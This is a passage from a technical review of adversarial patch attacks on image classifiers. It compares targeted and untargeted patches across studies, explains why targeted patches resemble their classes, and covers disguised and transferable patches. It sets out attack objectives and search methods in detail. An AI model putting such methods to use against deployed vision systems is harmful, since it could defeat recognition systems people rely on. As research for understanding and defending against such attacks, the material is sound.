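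The trend is believable, but the exact gaps are not, because the main text and the appendix define the two quantities differently. In the main text, the first is target success and the second is how often a classifier recognises the target class in the patch alone. The 97.8% given earlier as a target success rate follows the main text, and would be an error rate by the appendix's definition. Neither definition fits all the numbers. In another comparison, the appendix's definitions give an error rate of 99.83% and a target success rate of 99.98%, which is impossible because every target success is also an error. An error rate of 19.3% is also lower than the 25% of clean pictures that the paper's ResNet-50 gets wrong, unless the rate covers only pictures it had classified correctly.

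Forcing a chosen class was also harder in an older experiment that changed only one pixel per picture. According to Karmon and colleagues, Su and colleagues (2017) could cause an error in about 70% of small CIFAR-10 pictures this way, but could force a specific class in only 20% to 30%. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the gap can be wide even with few possible outputs when the attacker controls very little of the picture.

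### A worked example with class scores

Suppose a network gives a picture of a husky these scores: 8 for "husky", 6 for "Eskimo dog" and 1 for "toaster", with every other class lower. A patch that hides part of the dog might lower the husky score from 8 to 5. "Eskimo dog" now has the highest score, so an untargeted attack has succeeded. A targeted attack aiming for "toaster" would still have to raise that score from 1 to above 6.

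When the scores are converted to probabilities over these three classes alone, the patch lowers "husky" from 88% to 27% and raises "Eskimo dog" from 12% to 73%. "Toaster" rises sixfold, from 0.08% to 0.5%, even though its own score hasn't changed, but it is still far below both dog classes.

In general, the two conditions for success are

$$\text{any error:} \quad \max_{r \neq y} z_r > z_y \qquad\qquad \text{chosen class:} \quad z_{\hat{y}} > \max_{r \neq \hat{y}} z_r$$

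The untargeted attacker starts 2 points short in this example and can close the gap by lowering the true class's score, raising the runner-up's, or both. Any of the other 999 classes will do. The targeted attacker starts 7 points short and has to make one particular class beat all the rest. *Copy and Paste* (2019), which describes a faster way to start black-box attacks, leaves out untargeted attacks on ImageNet because an attacker could just swap one dog breed for another. In *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2025) describe the pictures that a network assigns to any one class as a narrow region, which the targeted attacker has to land inside.

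The example also suggests that the two goals call for different kinds of patch. Hiding the dog is enough to cause an error because it lowers the scores of "husky" and "Eskimo dog", but it does little to raise the score of "toaster". To make the network output "toaster", the attacker normally has to add something that raises that score.

### Flat colours and class textures

*PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) tested this almost directly by comparing single-colour patches with patches that carry the texture of the target class, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures and four convolutional networks. The attacks are black-box and image-specific, and they place several rectangles on each picture, so "area" here means the total area covered.

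In the flat-colour attacks, a search chose the size and position of three rectangles on each picture, and in one version their colours as well. Grey rectangles reduced accuracy to 0% on all four networks while covering 5.4% to 7.9% of the picture on average. Coloured rectangles did the same while covering 4.1% to 6.2%. When the search had to make the network predict a randomly chosen class, the coloured rectangles succeeded on only 25% to 28% of pictures, even though they covered 14% to 19% of the picture.

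With class textures, the target success rate rose above 99% at about 10% of the area. The table gives results for the residual and dense networks, with the average covered area in brackets.

| Attack | Network | Untargeted: accuracy left | Targeted: target success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three coloured rectangles | ResNet-50 | 0.0% (5.4%) | 25.9% (18.5%) |
| | DenseNet-121 | 0.0% (5.7%) | 24.9% (19.4%) |
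| Textured squares, 2% each | ResNet-50 | 0.3% (3.1%) | 97.6% (7.8%) |
| | DenseNet-121 | 0.3% (3.1%) | 97.1% (7.9%) |
| Textured squares, 4% each | ResNet-50 | 0.3% (5.1%) | 99.7% (10.0%) |
| | DenseNet-121 | 0.5% (5.1%) | 99.9% (10.2%) |

The textures come from a dictionary that Yang and colleagues built in advance, without access to the four attacked networks. They started with training pictures of each class and used a heatmap from VGG19 to keep only the regions that mattered for recognising it. They then summarised the texture of those regions with Gram matrices, which earlier researchers had used to transfer the style of one picture to another. If $F_a(i)$ is the response of filter $a$ at position $i$ in some layer, the Gram matrix of that layer has the entries

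$$G_{ab} = \sum_i F_a(i)\, F_b(i)$$

An entry is large when two filters tend to respond at the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, the matrix records which features occur together but not where. For a lionfish, it preserves the stripes but not the outline.

Yang and colleagues joined these matrices from four layers into one long vector per picture, then grouped each class's vectors into 30 clusters. For each cluster, they started with random noise and adjusted its pixels over 10,000 steps until its Gram matrices matched the cluster's centre. This gave 30 texture images for each of the 1,000 classes.

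The search then only picks pieces from the dictionary. A small recurrent network makes five choices in sequence: two coordinates for where to place a square on the picture, one of the 30 textures, and two coordinates for which part of that texture to cut out. The attack pastes the square, submits the picture to the attacked network, and computes a reward. For a targeted attack, the reward is the logarithm of the target's probability; for an untargeted one, it is the logarithm of one minus the true class's probability. Reinforcement learning makes choices with a high reward more likely in the next round. If the rewards stop improving before the attack succeeds, the square stays and a new search adds another, up to ten in the targeted attacks.

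The flat-colour attack uses three rectangles of any size and the textured attack uses up to ten small squares, but texture seems to be the difference that matters. An older attack searches by random sampling and covers pictures with flat-coloured rectangles. With a free choice of colour, it made ResNet-50 predict the chosen class on 24.8% of pictures, while hiding 70% of the picture. When Yang and colleagues used the same sampling method with textured squares, the success rate was 99.8% with 10.9% of the picture covered. This took 14,345 queries on average, against 8,643 with reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning mostly saved queries.

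A quarter of the targeted attempts with single-colour patches worked, so Yang and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that these patches can remove information but can't add any. Coloured rectangles have edges and a hue, which may be almost enough for a network to predict some classes. Covering part of the image also lowers the scores of competing classes, which can be enough when the target's score was already close to theirs. The results don't show which targets succeeded, so it is hard to say how much each effect contributed.

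Forcing a chosen class is also harder than causing any error when the patches are textured. With squares of 2%, the targeted attack covered two and a half times as much of the picture as the untargeted one, and on ResNet-50 it used 16 times as many queries. The difference was larger on a 152-layer residual network that its developers had hardened against faint noise. Coloured rectangles covering 0.5% of the picture reduced its accuracy from 61.6% to 0%, but the textured attack had to cover 13.4% to force the chosen class on 94.6% of pictures.

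### How much more area a chosen class needs

Brown and colleagues noted that their universal, targeted, black-box patches had to be much larger than an untargeted patch made with white-box access for one picture and one location. These patches differ in their goal, the range of pictures and positions they must work for, and the attacker's access to the model, so the comparison can't show how much of the extra size is due to the goal.

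*Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023) isolates the effect of the attacker's goal much better. Its method, DevoPatch, assumes that the attacker sees only the network's top class, not its scores. It pastes a large rectangle from a real photograph of another class over the picture, which is usually enough to change the output. It then moves the rectangle's corners by small random steps and keeps the changes that shrink the rectangle while the attack still succeeds. The untargeted version also starts with a photograph of a random other class, so the two versions differ mainly in which outputs count as success.

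Both versions succeeded on all 1,000 test pictures, so the whole difference appears in the area they needed:

| Network | Untargeted | Targeted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 10.0% | 23.8% | 2.4 |
| ViT-B | 13.8% | 26.0% | 1.9 |
| Mixer-B | 14.8% | 25.5% | 1.7 |

ViT-B is a transformer and Mixer-B is built from fully connected layers. On all three designs, forcing a chosen class took roughly twice as much area as causing any error. The absolute areas are large because the method does not optimise the pasted pixels. The ratio might differ for optimised patches, but it is close to the one Yang and colleagues found with textures.

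The same experiment also replaced the photograph with a plain white, blue, green, yellow or pink image. The untargeted attack still succeeded on at least 99.9% of pictures, at 13.5% to 15.3% of the area, but the targeted attack rarely succeeded. Its published success rates run from 0.07 to 0.12 under a heading in percent, but 0.07% of 1,000 pictures is less than one picture. The values are more likely fractions, which would mean 7% to 12%.

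### Finding a targeted patch is harder too

An attacker without the network's weights also has to find the right pixels by trial and error. Croce and colleagues compared a random search with a gradient-based white-box attack on 500 ImageNet pictures. Both attacks optimised the patch and its position separately for each picture, and the targeted versions used a random target class for each one.

| Attack | Side in pixels | VGG | ResNet |
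|---|---|---|---|
| Random search, untargeted, up to 10,000 queries | 20 | 87.8% | 79.5% |
| Random search, targeted, up to 50,000 queries | 40 | 72.7% | 55.6% |
| Gradients, untargeted | 20 | 98.3% | 82.2% |
| Gradients, targeted | 40 | 99.4% | 94.8% |

With random search, the targeted attack's success rate was 15 points lower than the untargeted attack's on VGG and 24 points lower on ResNet, even though its patch had four times the area and it used five times the queries. A larger patch and more queries should not hurt, so the gap under equal conditions is probably at least this large. Because the untargeted attack cannot succeed on more than 100% of pictures, the gap for this method at 40 pixels and 50,000 queries should be between 15 and 27 points on VGG and between 24 and 44 on ResNet.

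With gradients the order is reversed, and the targeted attack does better on both networks. Its patches were four times as large, and the extra area more than made up for the harder goal. Croce and colleagues didn't report targeted patches at 20 pixels or untargeted ones at 40, so we can't tell from their results how large the gap is at 20 pixels, or how much extra area would cancel it. At 40 pixels the upper limit applies again, so the gap can be at most 0.6 points on VGG and 5.2 on ResNet.

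Together, the two halves of the table show that 40-pixel patches forcing the chosen class exist for nearly every picture, but the random search often failed to find them. The median number of queries supports this, rising from 429 for an untargeted attack to 14,407 for a targeted one on VGG, and from 438 to 34,775 on ResNet.

Croce and colleagues also reran Yang and colleagues' textured attack with a single square per picture. A square 20 pixels wide caused an error on 46% of pictures for VGG and 49% for ResNet. Even at 40 pixels wide, the square forced the chosen class on only 5% of pictures for VGG and 6% for ResNet. The success rates above 99% thus depend on using several squares that cover about 10% of the picture, three times the area of one 40-pixel square.

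The gap between targeted and untargeted attacks widens as the attacker sees less of the network's output. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* also tests Croce and colleagues' random search when the attacker sees only the top class. On ResNet-152, the search caused an error on 55.4% of pictures with patches covering 10% of the picture, but it forced the chosen class on only 0.1% with patches covering 24%. Yang and colleagues' coloured rectangles caused an error on 99.5% of pictures but forced the chosen class on only 1.8%.

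This makes sense because an attacker who can see the scores can tell when a change lifts the target from 900th place to second, and can keep that change. An attacker who sees only the top class can't distinguish it from a change that did nothing. An untargeted search has this problem too, but it has a much shorter distance to cover before the output changes. DevoPatch avoids the problem by starting with the target class already on top and then shrinking the patch.

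### Untargeted errors favour certain classes

The difficulty of forcing a chosen class also depends on which class the attacker chooses. *Almost for Free* (2026) reports the errors caused by an untargeted attack that runs the whole picture through a small image filter. On a residual network, 20.1% of the successful attacks produced "swing" and 10.4% "mountain bike". With a weaker filter, "window screen" alone accounted for 39.1%. If errors were spread evenly over ImageNet's classes, each class would account for about 0.1%.

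An attacker who wanted "window screen" would get it more than a third of the time from the untargeted attack, but the same attack would be nearly useless for most other target classes. These filters change every pixel, unlike patches, which may well favour other classes. Still, the result is a reason to distrust any comparison of targeted and untargeted attacks that uses a single target class.

### Both goals on the same palmprint networks

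Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CAAP*, give one of the most detailed comparisons so far, though for a different task and with one target per dataset. The networks they attack identify people from 128-by-128-pixel greyscale pictures of the palm. The patch is a cross with arms 40 pixels long and 10 wide, covering about 4.3% of the picture. Its texture is the same for every picture, but a helper network adjusts the patch's position, angle, scale and brightness for each one.

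Liu and colleagues optimised separate patches for untargeted and targeted attacks, with access to the attacked network's weights in both cases. Four of the seven networks are general image classifiers, and the other three (CompNet, CCNet and CO3Net) are specialised for palmprints. Each cell gives the untargeted success rate followed by the targeted one, in percent.

| Network | IITD | Tongji | AISEC |
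|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 97.45 / 1.83 | 99.60 / 10.44 | 99.79 / 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 88.71 / 17.31 | 95.95 / 46.52 | 97.90 / 0.00 |
| MobileNetV2 | 96.46 / 25.11 | 99.03 / 61.15 | 71.64 / 0.84 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 98.74 / 16.53 | 95.52 / 74.77 | 95.59 / 8.82 |
| CompNet | 92.98 / 99.65 | 99.80 / 100.00 | 99.16 / 100.00 |
| CCNet | 79.48 / 86.38 | 99.83 / 100.00 | 88.42 / 83.79 |
| CO3Net | 87.39 / 99.44 | 99.60 / 100.00 | 97.88 / 100.00 |

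IITD and Tongji are public datasets with 460 and 600 palms, and AISEC is a private one with 52. The untargeted rates count pictures the network classified correctly without the patch. The targeted rates also leave out pictures the network already assigned to the target, which makes little difference here because the networks were almost always right on clean pictures.

Averaged over the four general classifiers, the untargeted patches succeeded on 95% of IITD pictures and the targeted ones on 15%. On AISEC the averages were 91% and 3%. Targeted patches did much better on ImageNet, where the 48-pixel patches in *Tutorial 10* covered a similar share of the picture and averaged 92% target success. Part of the reason may be that palms look much alike and differ in fine lines running across the whole hand, so a small patch can interrupt those lines but has little room to reproduce another person's.

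The three specialised networks show the opposite, with the targeted patch succeeding more often than the untargeted one in eight of nine cases. The inequality still holds, because it applies to a single patch and these are two different patches. When CompNet assigns 99.65% of the IITD pictures to the target palm, it gets all of those pictures wrong, so the targeted patch would also have been the better untargeted attack. The untargeted optimisation failed to find anything as good. The difference is even clearer with a square version of the patch, which had 67% untargeted success on CompNet and 99% targeted.

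One possible explanation is that a fixed target makes the optimisation more consistent. The untargeted loss is low whenever any wrong identity outscores the true one, so different pictures can push the same pixels towards different identities, and the updates partly cancel. With a single target, every picture pushes the patch towards the same identity. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, a low untargeted success rate may reflect poor optimisation, and anyone measuring a network's vulnerability should also try a few fixed targets and count all the errors they cause.

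It is less clear why the specialised networks are so much easier to force into a chosen class. Liu and colleagues suggest that a cross-shaped patch works well against networks that depend on long, continuous lines. But on IITD, the square patch also reached 98% or more against two of the three specialised networks, so shape can't be the main reason.

The main weakness of this comparison is that it uses only one target per dataset. In Fendley and colleagues' tests, success rates on one network ranged from 6% to 98% depending on the target class, so a gap measured with one target could be far from typical. But an unlucky choice of targets probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The targeted success rate on VGG-16 stayed below 11% in all three datasets, each with a different target palm, and on IITD none of the eight attacks that Liu and colleagues compared forced the target on more than 4%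 of the pictures.

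## Why do targeted patches tend to look like the class they force?

A universal targeted patch has to work on pictures that contain nothing of the target class, so the patch has to supply the evidence for that class. Networks recognise classes partly by colours, textures and parts that people can also recognise, and optimisation tends to produce these features in the patch. The resemblance is only partial, though. A photograph of a toaster makes a poor toaster patch, and some effective patches look like something else.

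### What the patches look like

Brown and colleagues' toaster sticker is a disc of bright, swirling colours containing a shiny shape that resembles a toaster, at least to some viewers. *Tutorial 10* says such a patch looks only roughly like a toaster, but the 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* says Brown and colleagues' patch does not look like a real object.

The tutorial's patches resemble their classes most clearly at the smallest size, 32 pixels. The goldfish patch shows a recognisable goldfish, with an eye and the typical orange colour. The school bus patch is yellow, the lipstick patch pink and the pineapple patch greenish. At 64 pixels the patterns are more stretched and abstract. The goldfish patch still has orange areas and spots that could be eyes, but it no longer shows one distinct fish. The top of the pineapple patch could pass for leaves.

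The resemblance doesn't come from the starting image, since the tutorial's patches start as uniform grey and Pintor and colleagues start theirs from random pixels. Pintor and colleagues print their ten finished patches next to the target labels, which include "banana", "typewriter keyboard" and "electric guitar", but they don't discuss what the patches look like. Readers have to judge the resemblance already knowing each patch's target class.

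*Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (2021) describes the strongest patches found against several networks trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Many resembled their target class, including a police van, a ladybug and an orange, and one had the characteristic texture of a fire salamander. The exception was a network trained with the paper's own defence. Recognisable patches from the other networks didn't fool it, and attacks on it produced no recognisable pattern, so a patch's appearance depends on the network as well as the class.

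### Why the patch has to supply the evidence

A universal patch can't rely on the details of any one picture, and the scoring formula for residual networks, introduced earlier, shows what it can rely on. If $P$ is the set of cells in the final 7 by 7 grid that the patch mainly affects, the score of the target class $\hat{y}$ splits into two parts:

$$z_{\hat{y}} = b_{\hat{y}} + \frac{1}{49}\Big(\sum_{(i,j) \in P} f_{ij} \cdot w_{\hat{y}} \;+ \sum_{(i,j) \notin P} f_{ij} \cdot w_{\hat{y}}\Big)$$

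The patch mostly controls the first sum, while the second comes mostly from the picture, which changes at every step and rarely shows the target class. To make the first sum large on every picture, the patch has to produce feature vectors $f_{ij}$ that point towards $w_{\hat{y}}$. The network's training has adjusted $w_{\hat{y}}$ to match the vectors that real photographs of the class produce, so a patch can succeed by triggering some of the same features. For a goldfish, these might include orange scales and a round eye. The split between the two sums is only approximate, since a cell near the patch's edge responds to both the patch and the picture.

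If the evidence adds up in this way, a patch should work better on pictures that already contain some of it. The tutorial reports that its patches work especially well when the picture is similar in meaning to the target class, as when the goldfish patch is placed on a picture of another fish, but it shows only a few examples.

Better evidence comes from universal perturbations, the faint noise patterns that cover a whole picture. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) compared targeted universal noise with targeted image-specific noise on an 18-layer residual network with ten broad classes. When they magnified the universal patterns, they could see dog and cat heads, birds and the outlines of cars. Image-specific noise for the same classes didn't look like anything.

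Park and colleagues then tested whether the recognisable parts of a universal pattern were the parts that forced the target class. They cut 64 random squares, each 80 pixels wide, out of the pattern and tested each one separately. The squares that forced the target class most often were also the easiest to recognise as that class. Where differences in noise strength were a problem, the researchers scaled all the squares to equal strength before testing, but they still judged recognisability by eye.

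They also shifted the noise horizontally and vertically. The target success rate of image-specific noise fell to 10%, which is chance level with ten classes, once the noise had moved by more than eight pixels. Universal noise kept some of its effect over much larger shifts, although it had not been shifted during optimisation. One would expect this if the universal pattern contains something like an object, since a convolutional network responds to an object in much the same way wherever it appears.

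Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, studied the same question by comparing class scores rather than looking at the patterns. They recorded the network's full list of class scores for a picture alone, for the noise alone and for the two added together, then calculated how strongly the combined scores correlated with each of the other two lists.

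Zhang and colleagues first tested the method by adding pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 of 1,000 pairs, the network gave the sum the same class as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those cases the sum's scores correlated more strongly with that photograph's scores than with the other's. Next they tried universal noise with the target class "sea lion" on VGG19. The combined scores correlated strongly with the noise's scores and hardly at all with the picture's. They conclude that the noise contains the features and the picture acts as noise to it. With image-specific noise, the combined scores correlated more strongly with the picture's scores, even though the network's output still changed to "sea lion".

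The main version of this analysis uses a single picture, but a second experiment supports it. If pictures act only as background, it shouldn't matter much which ones the attacker optimises on. Zhang and colleagues optimised universal noise for eight target classes on pictures from collections other than ImageNet. On VGG16, the average target success rate was 74.7% with Pascal VOC, a set of everyday objects, and 73.4% with Places365, a set of scenes. They found only a marginal gap between the results with these collections and with ImageNet.

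Neither group tested patches. The argument should also apply to patches, perhaps more strongly, because a patch replaces the pixels under it and so can make even less use of the original image.

### The connection to feature visualisation

Feature visualisation is a way to draw what a network responds to. It adjusts the pixels of an image to make a chosen output of the network as large as possible. For a class $k$, it looks for the image $x$ with the highest score $z_k(x)$. The targeted patch objective has this score as its first term:

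$$\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid x') = z_{\hat{y}}(x') - \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} \exp\big(z_i(x')\big)$$

Here $x'$ is the patched image. The first term rewards a high score for the target class, as in feature visualisation, except that only the pixels in the patch can change. The second term rewards low scores for the other classes. A universal targeted patch is therefore roughly a picture of what the network responds to for that class, confined to a small area and tested on many backgrounds.

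Conversely, *Efficient Visualization of Neural Networks with Generative Models and Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) found that images from its visualisation method could act as adversarial perturbations when added to ordinary pictures.

This connection may explain why the tutorial's larger patches look more abstract, though the tutorial doesn't test any explanation. The final score is an average over cells, so an eye or an area of orange that appears in several cells can raise the score in each of them. A larger patch has room to repeat the most effective parts, which may raise the score more than drawing one large, well-formed fish. Yang and colleagues' texture dictionary, which kept a lionfish's stripes but not its outline, supports the idea that the arrangement of parts matters less than their presence. But arrangement probably still matters somewhat, because each cell responds to a wide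 area of the picture.

Zhang and colleagues' noise also worked less well when they optimised it on plain white images or random noise instead of photographs. One likely reason is that an empty background contains little evidence for other classes, so weak evidence for the target class is enough during optimisation but not on a real photograph.

### When the evidence looks nothing like the class

Features that people don't associate with a class can still push a network towards it. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) used patches to look for such features in ResNet-50. They changed the internal values of an image generator, a network trained to produce realistic pictures, instead of changing pixels directly, and used its output as the patch. A penalty on fine-grained noise further encouraged patterns that a person could describe.

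Casper and colleagues designed one set of patches to make the network classify pictures of bees as flies. An ordinary pixel patch for this task showed fine, noisy patterns and no coherent object. The generator's patches showed coloured circles that reminded the researchers of traffic lights. When they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee, the network went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly".

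They call this a copy/paste attack, and it tests the interpretation of a patch better than a description does. If the patch had worked through some hidden pattern rather than the circles, a photograph with similar circles should have had no effect. However, the test is lenient. For most class pairs, Casper and colleagues allowed themselves up to ten different objects to paste, and they show the six most successful of 50 pictures. They describe their evaluation as a proof of concept.

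They also compared their patches with feature visualisations of the same classes. The visualisations of "fly" contained little that looked like a traffic light. In another example, the patches suggested that a blue object could make the network mistake an Indian elephant for an African one, but the visualisations of African elephants were no bluer than those of Indian elephants.

The difference makes sense because these patches only had to work on one kind of picture. A bee already provides much of the evidence for "fly", including wings and a small dark body, so the patch only needs to add enough to change the classification. A visualisation has no bee to start from, so it shows what is typical of flies in general. A patch that has to work on any picture can't rely on a bee being there either, so it should look more like its class than a patch made only for bees does.

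### Why a photograph of a toaster is a poor patch

A patch needs more than a resemblance to the target object to work well. As a control, Brown and colleagues pasted a photograph of a real toaster into random ImageNet pictures at a range of sizes, using 400 pictures for each size. The photograph did far worse than the optimised patches.

Casper and colleagues repeated the control with many classes. When they shrank photographs of the target class and pasted them over a sixteenth of the picture's area, ResNet-50 gave that class an average probability of 0.0024, compared with 0.001 for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Patches cropped from the centre of a photograph, which keep the object's texture at its original scale, did slightly worse, at 0.0018.

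A rough calculation shows why. A sixteenth of the picture corresponds to about three of the 49 cells. If the photograph changes the feature vector in each of those cells by about the length of an average vector, the changes add up to 6% of the total length in the clean picture. Under Yu and colleagues' idealised assumptions, a successful patch needs at least 71%. The photograph will also affect neighbouring cells, so the true figure is higher than 6%, but it's unlikely to come close to 71%.

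The optimised patch can force the "toaster" class by producing vectors that point in a similar direction to a real toaster's but are much longer. Like a caricature, it exaggerates the features that most influence the network's output and leaves out the rest. This fits Brown and colleagues' suggestion that a patch works by being more salient than any real object. It also explains how a patch that looks only vaguely like a toaster can be far better at producing "toaster" than a sharp photograph of one.

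Scale may also contribute. In many ImageNet photographs the main object fills much of the frame, so the network has been trained on fewer very small toasters than large ones. An optimised patch doesn't have this disadvantage, because the attacker optimises it at the size at which it will be used.

### Disguised patches

A patch can force a class without looking like it. Brown and colleagues made a toaster patch in the shape of a peace sign, with a penalty that kept its pixels close to a tie-dye pattern. This patch kept much of its power to fool the classifier.

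The disguised patch may still contain toaster features that are too faint for people to notice against the tie-dye. Faint noise can force a chosen class without any visible sign of that class, so a strong pattern with small deviations should be able to do the same. If so, optimisation produces the visible resemblance when the colours are unrestricted, and the attacker can remove much of it, though the patch will succeed less often.

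Casper and colleagues went further and trained patches to look like a class other than the target. They added three terms to the objective, one that rewarded a realistic appearance, one that rewarded patches another classifier confidently assigned to some class, and one that penalised resemblance to the target. The optimisation could settle on whichever other class worked best.

They made 100 of these patches, printed the ten most effective and photographed each one next to nine everyday objects. The network gave the target class an average probability of 0.31 in these photographs. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.32, and printing only the best patches probably raised the average, but it is still about 130 times what ordinary photographs of the target class achieved without being printed.

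The disguises weren't perfect. One patch targeting "pufferfish" clearly showed a crane, the bird, and the network classified it as one when given the patch as a full-sized image. But the crane had some of the patterning and colour of a pufferfish. Casper and colleagues suggest that shrinking the patch hides the finer details that make it a crane and leaves the pufferfish-like ones more prominent, which could explain why it acts as a pufferfish at the smaller size.

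### Measuring the resemblance

Nearly all the claims so far about what patches look like come from people who already knew the target class. Casper and colleagues warn that it is much easier to see a class in a patch when told what it is than to recognise it unprompted. Most people who know that a patch targets "pineapple" will find some leaves in it. A fairer test would be to show people unlabelled patches and ask them to choose the target from a list of classes.

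*Traversing the Subspace of Adversarial Patches* (2024), which studies patches against programs that locate objects in a picture, argues that the networks are too complex for any simple explanation of why a pattern looks as it does.

Another option is to show the patch alone to a classifier and record how often it outputs the target class. Casper and colleagues did this for seven methods of making patches, using the attacked network as the classifier. Of the seven, Brown and colleagues' method produced patches that the network assigned to the target class third most often. These pixel patches started from the generator's pictures of other classes, which probably made them less recognisable than patches that start from grey.

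The patch was optimised to raise this network's target score, so a high score for the patch alone is weak evidence that it resembles the class to people or other networks. A separate classifier would be more informative.

Kazoom and colleagues appear to report that targeted patches resemble their target class. Their paper defines "target-class success" in two ways. In the main text, it is the share of patches that a separate classifier assigns to the target class when shown the patch alone. If that definition applies, the 32-pixel patches' scores of 99.65% on DenseNet-121 and 93.79% on ResNet-50 would indicate a striking resemblance.

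But the figures probably measure target success on patched pictures, as stated in the appendix. They fall to 29.41% and 2.21% when the patches are placed at random positions, and a patch shown alone would have no position to vary. They are therefore weak evidence, at best, about what the patches look like.

Even a correct measurement of resemblance would be hard to interpret for this method. The generator starts from a seed patch, and two of its three training terms keep the result close to that seed in pixels and in the features of a third network. These terms preserve a resemblance to the target class if the seed already shows that class, and work against it if the seed shows something else.

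The seeds may already have contained evidence for the target class. When Kazoom and colleagues trained the generator only to reproduce the seed's pixels, without any term for the target class, target-class success was still 15% to 18%, depending on the position, compared with about 0.1% for a patch unrelated to the target. The measure could instead be unreliable, and classifying the seeds on their own would help to tell which explanation is right.

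### What untargeted patches look like

Much less is known about what untargeted patches look like. They don't need to look like anything in particular, since even Yang and colleagues' plain grey rectangles caused errors. A universal untargeted patch may still resemble one wrong class, because the optimisation could end up favouring it.

As explained earlier, an untargeted step favours the wrong classes that already have a high probability. For a universal patch, this push towards class $k$ is averaged over pictures:

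$$\text{push towards } k \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\Big[\Pr\big(k \mid A(p, x, l, t)\big)\,\mathbf{1}\{k \neq y_x\}\Big]$$

Early in the training of an untargeted patch, a picture of a husky mostly pushes the patch towards other dogs, and a picture of a school bus pushes it towards other vehicles. These pushes differ from picture to picture, so none of them is strong on average. If the patch happens to raise the score of one class a little on every picture, all the pictures push it further towards that class. The patch could then become a targeted patch for a class nobody chose, and might come to look like that class.

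*Universal adversarial perturbations* found that its untargeted noise pushed many of GoogLeNet's classes toward the same wrong labels. For each true class, the researchers noted the wrong label that the network gave to most pictures of that class. The classes fell into separate groups, and most classes within a group shared the same wrong label. The researchers call these shared labels "dominant labels" and suggest that they occupy large regions of the space of possible images.

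*FG-UAP* (2022), which proposes another way to make universal noise, gave each network the noise alone. In every case, the class the network assigned to the noise was also its most common wrong answer for pictures with the noise added. This suggests that untargeted noise also contributes evidence for one particular class. In Zhang and colleagues' correlation test, untargeted noise dominated the picture too, but less strongly than targeted noise did.

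It isn't clear how far this applies to patches. The studies discussed here don't count the wrong classes that universal untargeted patches produce, or report how a network classifies such patches alone. The closest comparison uses image-specific patches. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash, 2018) placed a 64-pixel patch in the top left corner of each of 50,000 ImageNet pictures, then used Grad-CAM to draw a heatmap of the regions that contributed most to the class the patch had produced.

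On a version of VGG19, 76% of the heatmap's total intensity fell inside the targeted patches but only 51% inside the untargeted ones, although both kinds covered 8% of the picture and almost always succeeded. The share is probably lower for untargeted patches because they can promote a class for which the picture already provides some evidence, as with the husky and the Eskimo dog, so less of the evidence has to come from the patch.

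However, heatmaps don't reliably show where the evidence is. Subramanya and colleagues also optimised targeted patches so that the heatmap would not highlight them. These patches still forced the target class on 78% of pictures, with only 7% of the heatmap's intensity inside the patch. On another network, trained on Pascal VOC, an ordinary universal patch for "bus" succeeded on 92.6% of pictures while the heatmap showed nothing inside the patch, even though the patch had not been optimised for this.

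## How well does a patch from one convolutional network work on another?

A targeted patch optimised on one network sometimes works fairly well on another and sometimes hardly at all. A patch from a residual network produced its target class on 65% of pictures when tried on a dense network, while patches from a VGG network did so on 2% or fewer. All of these patches succeeded more than 94% of the time on the networks they were optimised on.

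| Test | Source network | Test network | Target classes | Patch area | Success on source | Success on test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tutorial 10* | ResNet-34 | DenseNet-121 | 1 | 8.2% | 98.7% | 65.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 9.0% | 98.2% | 0.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | VGG19 | DenseNet-121 | 1,000 | 9.0% | 98.2% | 1.7% |
| Croce and colleagues | VGG | ResNet | 10 | 5.0% | 99.6% | 0.0% |
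| Croce and colleagues | ResNet | VGG | 10 | 5.0% | 94.9% | 3.3% |

### One patch from a residual to a dense network

The 65% comes from a test at the end of *Tutorial 10*. The notebook runs the same evaluation code on the finished 64-pixel pineapple patch, with DenseNet-121 in place of ResNet-34. DenseNet-121 ranked "pineapple" first on 65.28% of pictures and in the top five on 82.58%.

According to the notebook, some classes and patch sizes would transfer better than others, but it includes only this one result. Pineapple had the highest success rate of the tutorial's five classes at every patch size on ResNet-34, so it may be a favourable example.

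### A thousand patches from VGG19

Yang and colleagues ran a much broader test, using Brown and colleagues' method to make one patch for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on VGG19, then trying these patches on four other networks. The four included ResNeXt-50, a residual network whose blocks split into parallel paths, and MobileNet-V2, a small network designed for phones.

| Test network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under patch | Drop in points | Target success |
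|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 72.8% | 62.5% | 10.3 | 0.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.1% | 57.8% | 16.3 | 1.7% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 76.2% | 65.3% | 10.9 | 0.1% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 68.8% | 56.0% | 12.8 | 0.1% |

Without any patch, the target success rate on these networks is at most 0.1%, so only DenseNet-121 shows any sign of targeted transfer. On VGG19 itself, the patches reduced accuracy to 0.2%.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the patches overfit to VGG19 and that their own texture dictionary, which also comes from VGG19, is a better design. Its textured squares nearly always forced the target class on the other networks. But the comparison doesn't show that textures transfer better than optimised pixels, because only the texture attack could query the attacked network, up to 50,000 times per picture.

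### Patches between VGG and ResNet in both directions

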